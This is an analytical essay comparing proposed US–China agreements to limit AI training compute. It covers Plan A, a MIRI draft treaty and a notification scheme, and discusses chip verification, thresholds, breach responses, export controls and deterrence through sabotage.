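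### The 98.5% estimate

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and move their chips into data centres that both can inspect. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, reports in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* that the group estimates the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

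Investigators would begin with the giant data centres, then trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies. That figure describes where chips are when nobody is hiding them, so it isn't enough to estimate what a hostile state could conceal.

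A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the main result of the group's supplement on covert projects. The supplement assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by another member of the team, gives the median as roughly 0.5%.

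These are informed judgements that nobody has tested by trying to find hidden chips. The team says that its members had different intuitions and that it remains substantially uncertain. The judgements are also about "unambiguous evidence", and Washington might have strong suspicions well before it had proof.

The percentages also refer to different totals. Alexander applies the 98.5% to China's own chips, while the supplement's range is a share of the whole world's compute. By Epoch AI's figures, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the supplement's median of 0.5% would be 110,000, or nearly 6% of China's 1.9 million. The United States could then account for about 94% of China's chips. That makes 98.5% look optimistic for China alone, though the conversion is rough because the scenario's deal begins years later, when China's share of the world's compute may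 be different.

### What could the missing chips do?

The table shows how long hidden chip stocks of different sizes would take to do 10^26 FLOP, if each H100-equivalent delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s and the chips can work together efficiently. The last row uses the supplement's median for the start of the scenario's deal, when the world has far more compute.

| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
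|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's compute, end of 2025 | 28,000 | about 100 days |
| 0.5% of the world's, end of 2025 | 110,000 | 26 days |
| 1.4% of the world's, end of 2025 | 310,000 | 9 days |
| Median in the Plan A scenario | 1.5 million | 2 days |

A state could use any of these stocks to break an agreement that banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Overtaking everyone else would be much harder. Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the AI Futures Project's calculation, a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive military advantage.

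The argument for the decade starts from a project with 0.5% of the world's compute, a two-hundredth of the total. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) about five times faster. If the same ratio holds for small projects, this one would need about 40 years for work that the whole world's compute could do in one. Stolen or published ideas would shorten that. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that a covert project could use about 38% of the world's total AI progress if all research were public, and 7% under the strictest secrecy.

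Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a small hidden project could succeed in two years, the big open projects could succeed in a few months, and the world without an agreement would be even more dangerous than he thinks. That is a fair argument for having an agreement, but it is less reassuring about whether the agreement would hold. The open projects would be keeping to a limit and the hidden one wouldn't, so the hidden project would only have to move faster than the others were allowed to.

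The team doesn't treat the decade as guaranteed either. The member who reports the 0.5% median also sees a roughly 20% risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or gets close enough to force the other side to act. That is a high risk given how small the team expects the hidden share to be.

Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to Plan A, worries more about declared chips than hidden ones. Under the plan, governments restrict new software methods but let declared compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, the AI Futures Project's own ratio implies that an intelligence explosion would be 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040. Having found 98.5% of the chips, or even all of them, would not help the other side if a state abandoned the agreement and used its declared data centres.

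Forethought leans towards freezing chip production at first and letting software improve slowly. A freeze would make inspectors' work easier because the stock of chips they had to count would stop growing. But Forethought concedes that better software is likely to leak to covert projects, and each leak could let a hidden cluster do more with the chips it has. Such an agreement would therefore need a more complete count of existing chips at the start than Plan A does.

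## What would an agreement on training compute have to say?

An agreement would have to specify what inspectors count, which places a host must let them enter, and who will act on what they find. Three fairly detailed designs exist, none written by a government.

The mildest proposal comes from the 2026 article in War on the Rocks. To prevent surprises, the United States and China would tell each other in advance about any training run above an agreed amount of compute. The agreement would not cap compute, so either country could train as large a model as it liked if it gave notice and accepted monitoring. The article presents this as a demanding test case, not a text ready to sign.

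In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the two countries jointly inspect data centres and jointly control the supply of new chips. They then raise a ceiling on what AI systems can do, at the same time and rate.

The strictest design is also the only one written as a treaty. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains fifteen draft articles and a commentary. The agreement is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist yet.

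| | Warning agreement | Plan A | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent surprise | Delay superintelligence until about 2040 | Halt progress, perhaps for decades |
| Founding parties | United States and China | United States and China | United States and China |
| Limit on training | None, if the run is declared and monitored | A ceiling on capability that both raise together | 10^24 FLOP for a new model |
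| Chips covered | Those of laboratories, cloud providers and large clusters | All new chips and nearly all existing ones | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Developers' methods | Hidden as far as possible | Published | Open to both governments' inspectors |
| Body in charge | Joint technical secretariat | A consortium of governments | Executive Council and Coalition Technical Body |
| If the deal fails | Consequences agreed beforehand | Each side can destroy the other's newer chips | Sanctions, with force as a last resort |

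The designs depend on different beliefs about the danger. A warning agreement makes sense if both governments expect to keep developing AI and neither thinks a short lead would last. Plan A requires both governments to fear a race more than they want to win it. The MIRI draft also requires them to be frightened enough to give up most of the benefits of better AI.

### What exactly would the limit cover?

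The MIRI draft sets two main thresholds. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the run in the earlier examples. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller runs are allowed without it. The upper limit is low even by 2025 standards, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose a cautious limit on compute.

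A number like this is useful only with sound counting rules. AI chips can do arithmetic in formats of differing precision, and a developer might switch formats to report a smaller total. The draft therefore counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

An agreement also needs a rule for existing models. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can forbid large-scale further training. The draft caps it at 10^23 FLOP per run. Ten successive runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each stay under that cap but add up to nearly 10^24. Inspectors would have to approve each run, so they could spot the pattern, but a final text should say when separate runs count as one. A warning agreement has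 the same problem if three companies in different countries each do a third of a training run.

The draft requires parties to declare any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, so it also has to define a cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. The authors assume each chip works about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier examples. At that speed, 16 H100s would take a week to do 10^22 FLOP and two years to do 10^24.

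That is a sensible way to choose the number, but it sets the threshold where enforcement is weakest. The authors are unsure how easily investigators could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

Parties would have 120 days to gather these clusters into declared sites and register their locations, chip numbers, chip types and connections. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction, so a party could not remove 8,000 working chips from the count by reporting them as failures.

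Plan A's ceiling on capability sounds closer to what governments care about, but both sides would have to agree on how to measure capability. The plan also caps growth in the production of chips and robots at fourfold a year. In its scenario, the United States is allowed 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, more than 200 times the world's stock at the end of 2025. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, predicts that this will be the hardest part to negotiate, because there is no obvious point for the two sides to settle on.

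### Why the threshold can't stay where it is

How quickly a fixed limit goes out of date depends on how quickly training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, something that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^24 ÷ 3^t. The requirement has fallen to a tenth when 3^t = 10, so

t = log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

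After 4.2 years, the compute needed to match the largest model that the MIRI draft would allow today falls to a hundredth, from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. Under the draft, a developer could then train such a model without telling anybody. If the cap stayed at 10^24 FLOP, it would by then allow a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today.

Small clusters become a problem even sooner. Under the paper's assumptions, 16 H100s can do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, half of today's 10^24 limit. If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for the same result halves in under eight months. After that, a year-long secret run on an undeclared cluster of this size could match what a run at today's limit achieves now.

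The rate at which training becomes more efficient is uncertain. The compute needed would fall tenfold in 3.3 years if efficiency doubled each year, or in 1.4 years if it rose fivefold each year. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, and a treaty body might have little warning of a similar jump.

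Governments could respond by lowering the threshold or by slowing the research, and the MIRI draft does both. It restricts work on better training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on faster AI chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. But it also acknowledges that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI, and interviews seem a weak defence against such work.

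The parties also might not lower the threshold in time. The head of the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's secretariat, could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's only founding members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus. Scher and colleagues see consensus as protection, because neither government could weaken the rules alone. But a fixed threshold becomes weaker as algorithms improve, and either government could block a reduction. The draft's review conferences meet every three years, and in that time the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 27.

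A better rule might lower the threshold by two thirds every year unless both governments agreed to stop. A deadlock would then leave the limit about as strict as before. But the threshold would fall quickly, from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 in just over four years, and companies would press hard for exemptions. The draft already lets its technical body exempt areas such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

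A warning agreement could work for longer with an outdated compute threshold, because crossing the threshold only triggers a notice. But important runs would eventually fall below a fixed threshold, and repeatedly lowering it would require each side to reveal more of its ordinary research.

### How much would each side have to show?

Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a training run in the middle band, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, would first have to submit all its code, give officials supervised access to all its data, and estimate the compute. One American and one Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not take storage devices away, and the technical body would log who looked at the data, but it would also pass everything it learned to both governments, unfiltered.

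A Chinese official would read an American company's training code, and an American official would read a Chinese company's. There should be few new methods to steal, because the inspectors would allow only techniques on an approved list. It would still be remarkable if either government accepted this. For sensitive sites such as military data centres, the draft allows more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners, which some parties might see as unfair.

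Under the warning agreement, the joint secretariat would receive only narrowly specified records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. National law would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records. The parties would reveal less but be less sure of each other. The War on the Rocks article predicts that domestic opponents of a deal will use that doubt to demand more checks, each of which could expose more secrets.

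According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A would instead have frontier training centres publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques, while data centres serving customers would stay private. Inspectors could not steal methods that were already public, but a hidden project could use them too.

### Who decides that someone has cheated?

The MIRI draft gives the fullest procedure:

1. A party that suspects another tells it, and also informs the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain.
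2. If the explanation fails to satisfy, the accuser can ask the council for help, including a challenge inspection.
3. If the council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch it and check any people or vehicles that leave. Any one country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year.
4. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action.

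This is quick by the standards of arms control, but the 32,000-chip site from the earlier example could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in about 22 hours. Inspectors would therefore nearly always be looking for evidence of a finished run.

The draft's more serious weakness is that it doesn't take away the accused state's vote. An inspection needs consensus on a council of two, the United States and China. If Washington suspected a site in China, Beijing could veto the inspection and then any finding against itself. Washington could do the same if it were accused. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by giving neither the accusing state nor the accused a vote.

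Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China each run their own verification, with access to everything the technical body collects. That may well satisfy the two governments, but each verdict would come from a single country, and other countries would have to decide whether to believe it. The draft then lets a party with "credible evidence" act alone against the violator, and the council reviews the action afterwards. That review also needs consensus, so a government on the council could block criticism of its own action.

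Negotiators could fix some of these problems fairly easily. Each founding member could have a yearly quota of challenge inspections that need no one's approval, much like the quotas under New START. The technical body could also publish what its inspectors saw, even if the council disagreed about what it meant.

Under the warning agreement, the parties would decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be, so they wouldn't have to invent penalties during a crisis. Somebody must still establish that a breach happened, and a secretariat governed jointly by two rivals could deadlock on that, as the MIRI council could.

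### Getting out

Most arms control treaties let a party leave. The MIRI draft does too, but it requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The notice period alone offers little protection, because a site like Colossus 2 could complete a 10^26 FLOP run about 85 times in a year. The draft therefore requires a departing state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment before it leaves. After leaving, it could still face sanctions or force.

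A small country might comply with a requirement to ship its AI industry abroad if it lost faith in the treaty, but it is hard to picture the United States or China doing so. The authors acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, as North Korea showed. They also mention stronger options that they left out. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently disable its chips, or new chips could need regular permission from several governments to keep working. The parties could also put their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize the hardware if the owner withdrew. Friendly states would gain influence as hosts, though Trump has promised to keep American companies from building data centres abroad.

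Plan A relies on the switches. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the chips that the other had added since the deal began. Plan A's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought presents it as the plan's answer to the danger that a much larger stock of chips would make a later race faster. The arrangement gives both governments a strong reason to stay in the deal, but it also gives a rival, or anyone who breaks into the control system, the means to wreck a large part of the economy.

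### A pair of countries, a group of allies, or everyone?

All three designs start with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Two governments can therefore start a compute agreement, but they can't keep it going for decades by themselves.

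The MIRI draft uses hardware controls to encourage other states to join. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but officials would by default refuse sales to non-members. Non-members could still rent monitored chips inside member countries, though its authors would consider ending that too. For Taiwan, they point to its existing arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, which lets the IAEA inspect Taiwanese nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

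Allies would have very little say in such a treaty. Any member could raise a complaint or request an inspection. The council could invite selected members to its sessions, show them sensitive evidence and hear their arguments, but they would have no vote. The two founders could amend the treaty by themselves. Sales of chip-making machines between members would need the council's consensus, so a Dutch company would need permission from both China and the United States to sell one to South Korea.

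Plan A gives other countries about as little. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes them as observers who almost have a vote, and who follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. He thinks including them is not strictly necessary. This seems too dismissive, because the plan depends on chips from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands. If the United States later accused China of cheating, it would also be asking these governments for support when they had seen only the evidence it chose to share.

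The United States could instead begin with its allies and invite China later. One precedent is CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western countries coordinated controls on exports to the Communist bloc, including semiconductors. Members of an allied group could inspect each other's data centres, find the faults in their equipment, and vote on what the evidence showed. They would have plenty of leverage over the chip supply but no right to enter a Chinese data centre. If they also limited their own training, they might lose their lead within months. By the time China was invited, its rivals would have chosen the body's rules and staff, and China would probably demand a veto before joining. Allies could then lose their votes, but they would keep their trained inspectors and the habit of judging evidence for themselves.

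A universal treaty would give every state, including allies, a formal vote. Its findings would be the most widely believed, because governments with no stake in the rivalry would have helped to make them. But it would be slow to negotiate. Even START, which had only two parties, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of nearly 20,000 in that time. The negotiators would have to leave the treaty's numbers to a smaller body that could change them quickly, and they would then have to agree on who its members were.

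A workable compromise might let the two founders, the United States and China, control the thresholds while giving every member the right to see inspectors' reports. This would keep most of the speed of a two-party deal. Other governments could judge an accusation for themselves, even if they couldn't vote on it.

### Is Plan A really a deal?

Critics have examined Plan A more closely than the other two designs. The most important objection comes from *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on LessWrong, which argues that Plan A explains at length how two governments would watch and could destroy each other's compute, but hardly mentions how they would decide what to allow.

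The critic takes an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with models that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method because their safety checks depend on studying a model before anyone uses it. Chinese regulators think it is fine. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic objects that countries sign agreements to avoid settling disputes by raw power, and gives the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures as an example. A government would surely want to know what steps come between a disagreement and the destruction of its most valuable industry.

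A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still preferred its choice, and invited critics to propose something better. The reply argued that open research combined with mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even if governments had to improvise case by case. The post *Total research transparency would be nice* has the subtitle "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that", and the hope is that public evidence will do much to identify dangerous research and persuade people to stop it.

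The critic was not persuaded. A leader in Beijing or Washington would be exchanging a diffuse risk from AI for the definite risk of letting a rival trigger a shutdown. The rival might do so for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as its own economy depending less on chips. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear alarm, since radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a warning about dangerous AI would probably come from a panel of experts who disagreed with one another.

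The critic is right that this would discourage governments from signing. But the MIRI draft suggests that a written procedure wouldn't solve the problem by itself, since a two-member council that needs consensus also ends up bargaining. A default rule that a disputed method stays banned until both parties approve it would help more, because it would remove the need for threats over each new technique. Either party could then delay the other's research out of spite, so the rule would need a deadline or an outside panel.

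Another objection is that the plan assumes political abilities that neither the United States nor China has shown. Alexander acknowledges this on the American side by stipulating that the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave realistically. A president would have to propose joint regulation with China, and the policy would have to survive at least the elections of 2032 and 2036. China would have to publish its best companies' methods and admit American auditors. Even perfect monitoring could achieve nothing if a leader ignored the result.

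The critic also doubts that China would see a need for an agreement. In 2026 the United States led by perhaps eight months in AI models, but China was ahead in batteries, electricity supply, industrial robots and much else, and a confident rising power might not expect to lose. The Plan A author conceded that such confidence would undermine the argument that China would consent. If China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the country falling behind usually does. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the leader would agree, unless the leader is also afraid of the technology.

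On political will, Alexander reports that the authors hope trustworthy AI advisers will help voters and officials see which policies would work. That may help in the 2030s, but it can't explain how the deal gets signed. His better defence is that Plan A is a wish list people can use to judge what politicians offer. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the team also welcomes work on less desirable plans that governments might find easier to carry out.

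The remaining objection is that verification could give governments physical access to nearly everything people ask AI systems. Plan A allows services that keep no record of users' requests, but the critic points out that it caps chips for fully private use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while the cap for use without such protection is 100 billion. At those caps, about one chip in a million would be fully private. The Plan A author replied that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, and that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. If a larger share would work, the negotiated text should include it, since neither government would have much reason to add it later.

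### A smaller start

Several analysts of US–China relations would start with far less than any of these designs. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the official dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes arms control and export controls. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he also regards as modest. Both approaches suit two governments that have yet to define their "joint guardrails". But talks that exclude export controls will probably also leave out the question of who owns which chips, and every agreement on compute needs an answer to it.

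Scher and colleagues sketch a path from modest talks to their full treaty, which they call hypothetical. The first step is a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Next, the two countries set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and data centres, and notify each other of large training runs. Limits and full inspections come only after that.

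The notification stage is very close to the warning agreement, and the incident channel that Trump and Xi approved in September 2026 would fit into it. A few years of notices would also let each government compare the other's declarations with satellite images and chip sales, and find out how honest those declarations were before its own security depended on them.

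## What could states do about a breach, and when would force be lawful?

Suppose chips are missing from a country's register, satellite images show a new building with far more cooling than a warehouse needs, and a recomputed sample does not match the country's logs. The table lists how other governments could respond, from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What it involves | Whose help it needs | Legal position |
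|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The accused government explains itself | The accused | Lawful |
| Inspection | Inspectors visit the suspected site | The accused | Lawful if the host has agreed |
| Matching the breach | The accuser stops keeping the same rule | Nobody | Usually lawful after a serious breach |
| Supply cut-off | No new chips, machines, parts or repairs | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Usually lawful, subject to trade treaties |
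| Sanctions | Frozen assets, visa bans, limits on trade | The accused's main trading partners | Usually lawful, subject to trade treaties |
| Sabotage | Malware, or covert damage to power and cooling | Possibly nobody | Doubtful, and a use of force if the damage is serious |
| Armed raid | Troops or missiles seize or destroy the site | Often allied bases and airspace | Unlawful without self-defence, Security Council authority or valid consent |

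Most accusations would probably end at the first or second step, because an honest operator should usually be able to explain a fault. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for these steps in the MIRI draft treaty, hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting alone.

### Matching the breach

If one side stops keeping a rule, the other can stop too, as the United States did in 2023 when it withheld missile data from Russia. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this after a "material breach", meaning the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one can suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, any party except the violator can suspend its own obligations when the breach radically changes everyone's position, as a secret attempt to build superintelligence surely would.

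A rival with a site like Colossus 2 could match a breach by repeating a 10^26 FLOP run within days, so a state that cheated by that much would not keep its lead for long. This should deter a government that cheats to get ahead. But if the parties signed because they thought such models were dangerous, matching the breach would add a second dangerous model. A safer response would be to suspend a different obligation, such as giving inspectors access to an equal number of chips. Most allies couldn't match a large training run because they have no data centres big enough.

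### Cutting off chips and equipment

The United States can't by itself cut off China's supply of chips and chip-making machines. It needs Taiwan and South Korea to withhold processors and memory, and the Netherlands and Japan to withhold machines.

The United States restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023, with Japan restricting 23 types of equipment, according to Silicon UK's *US Urges Netherlands, Japan To Increase Chip Kit Restrictions For China*. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of buyers that exporters need a licence to supply. Much of the restriction on South Korean memory comes from the United States, which extended its rules in December 2024 to high-bandwidth memory made abroad with American technology.

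The largest remaining gap is in repairs. American toolmakers can't service equipment in China's advanced chip plants, but Dutch and Japanese firms still can, including machines they can no longer sell there (ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*). Chipmakers depend on this servicing to keep production running.

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close the gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, published that month, the bill would impose a countrywide ban on selling China immersion lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light to print circuits. SMIC uses these machines for its 7-nanometre chips, and China has no proven substitute for volume production. Five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, would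 also face tighter limits on equipment, spare parts and technical support.

Allies would get 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that Washington could extend this by up to 90 days. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to the allies' companies through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad if they depend on American technology.

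The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. According to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, and he was the last legislator whose approval it needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one. Negotiators had softened the section on repairs so that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines, rather than being banned outright. The same package included the Chip Security Act, with its location checks, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

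The Dutch government has publicly opposed the MATCH Act. Reuters' *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* reports that Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma objected to "cooperation by force" on a visit to Washington in June. On the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains and already included Japan and South Korea. Taiwan has endorsed the group without signing. In November Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that he aimed to stop the bill from passing. ASML has a lot to lose, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. Its finance chief argues that tighter limits would speed up China's development of competing machines.

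Cutting off a state's supplies would be a slow punishment for breaking a compute agreement, because the chips already in the country would keep working. If 3% failed each year, a country with two million chips would still have 1.94 million a year later. The MATCH Act's full 240 days for diplomacy would also leave time to finish two 90-day training runs. A cut-off could limit what a cheating state built over several years, but it couldn't stop a run already under way.

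The other weakness is that a government can't threaten to withhold something it already withholds. If the MATCH Act passes and works, China will have less to lose by breaking a later agreement. Washington could restore the threat by offering to relax the controls when China signs, on condition that they return after a breach. The allies would have to agree to relax the controls and later to restore them, by which time some of their companies would have rebuilt their Chinese business. The MIRI draft treats chipmaking machines more strictly than chips because chips lose their value in a few years, while a country that joined the treaty, bought a chip industry and then left would have it for much longer.

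### Sanctions and sabotage

Governments are mostly free to stop trading with each other unless they have promised otherwise. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found that an American trade embargo against Nicaragua did not break the general rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but did break a friendship treaty the two countries had signed in 1956. A compute agreement should therefore specify which sanctions the parties accept in advance.

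Sanctions hurt a small country far more than a large one, and states that imposed them on China would bear much of the cost themselves. Sanctions may not work on a small country either. North Korea had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty when the Security Council imposed sanctions on it after its 2006 nuclear test. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for acting against a state that has withdrawn from a treaty, but concede that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

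A state could sabotage the project directly. The model is Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. Similar malware might overheat a data centre's chips, or corrupt a training run slightly so that its developers waste months looking for the fault. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 guide by a group of international lawyers, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack that would be one. Destroying thousands of chips would probably qualify. Corrupting a training run might not, though it could still violate the other state's sovereignty.

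### Who has proposed using force?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made the best-known proposal in a 2023 essay for TIME. He wanted a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, and wrote that if a country outside the agreement violated it, member states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought governments should fear a broken moratorium more than a shooting war.

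The MIRI draft treaty turns this idea into a procedure called Protective Actions. A party could act on "credible evidence" that someone was developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or was about to. The target might be a member, a former member or a country that had never joined. The options include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes.

Under the draft, force must also be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the attacker must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. As soon as security permits, the attacker must publicly state what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It can't use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties, including the one attacked, promise not to retaliate if the action meets these conditions.

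Scher and colleagues acknowledge that comparable agreements usually don't mention the possible use of force. They prefer to spell it out because they think a clear threat deters better and written limits make abuse harder. But the attacking state decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, and a promise not to retaliate may not restrain a government whose data centres have just been attacked.

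The third proposal requires no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it got that far. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The name is a little misleading, because in nuclear deterrence states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to disable a project before it succeeds.

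Under MAIM, a worried state would start with espionage and covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks. In Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the last resort includes physical strikes on data centres and their power supply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make this escalation less dangerous by explaining the steps to each other beforehand, building AI sites far from cities, and letting rivals see into them. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers.

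### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Critics have focused on whether a government could tell when to strike. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that rivals would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM assumes. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* (Modern War Institute) questions the common belief that great powers will be able to identify the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) warns that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early.

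Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections.

That is a reasonable answer to someone who prefers an unrestrained race, but it doesn't remove the danger of attacking an innocent project. Suppose intelligence agencies watch 20 large projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. They recognise the real one 80% of the time and wrongly suspect each of the others 10% of the time. On average they will raise 0.8 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about 70% of their alarms will be false. A government can tolerate that rate if it is only watching, but not if it has promised to attack whenever there is an alarm.

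According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the MIRI researcher David Abecassis argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft treaty, set out his views in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which does not speak for the institute. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. If those projections are wrong, they say, states could use better monitoring to enforce an earlier red line. That would leave more time to act, but it would also catch more projects that would never have become dangerous.

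Some critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so Rehman and colleagues see little reason for it to stop. If losing the project is worth 0 and winning is worth 10, racing with a 90% chance of sabotage is worth 1 on average, which is still better than stopping.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race would get slower and more expensive, because a determined state would have to protect itself against every kind of attack. Doing so would also expose its intentions, which its rivals could use to justify stronger measures. In the example, racing stops being worthwhile once protection costs more than 1, so their point has some merit, but the approach works by making the eventual confrontation more severe.

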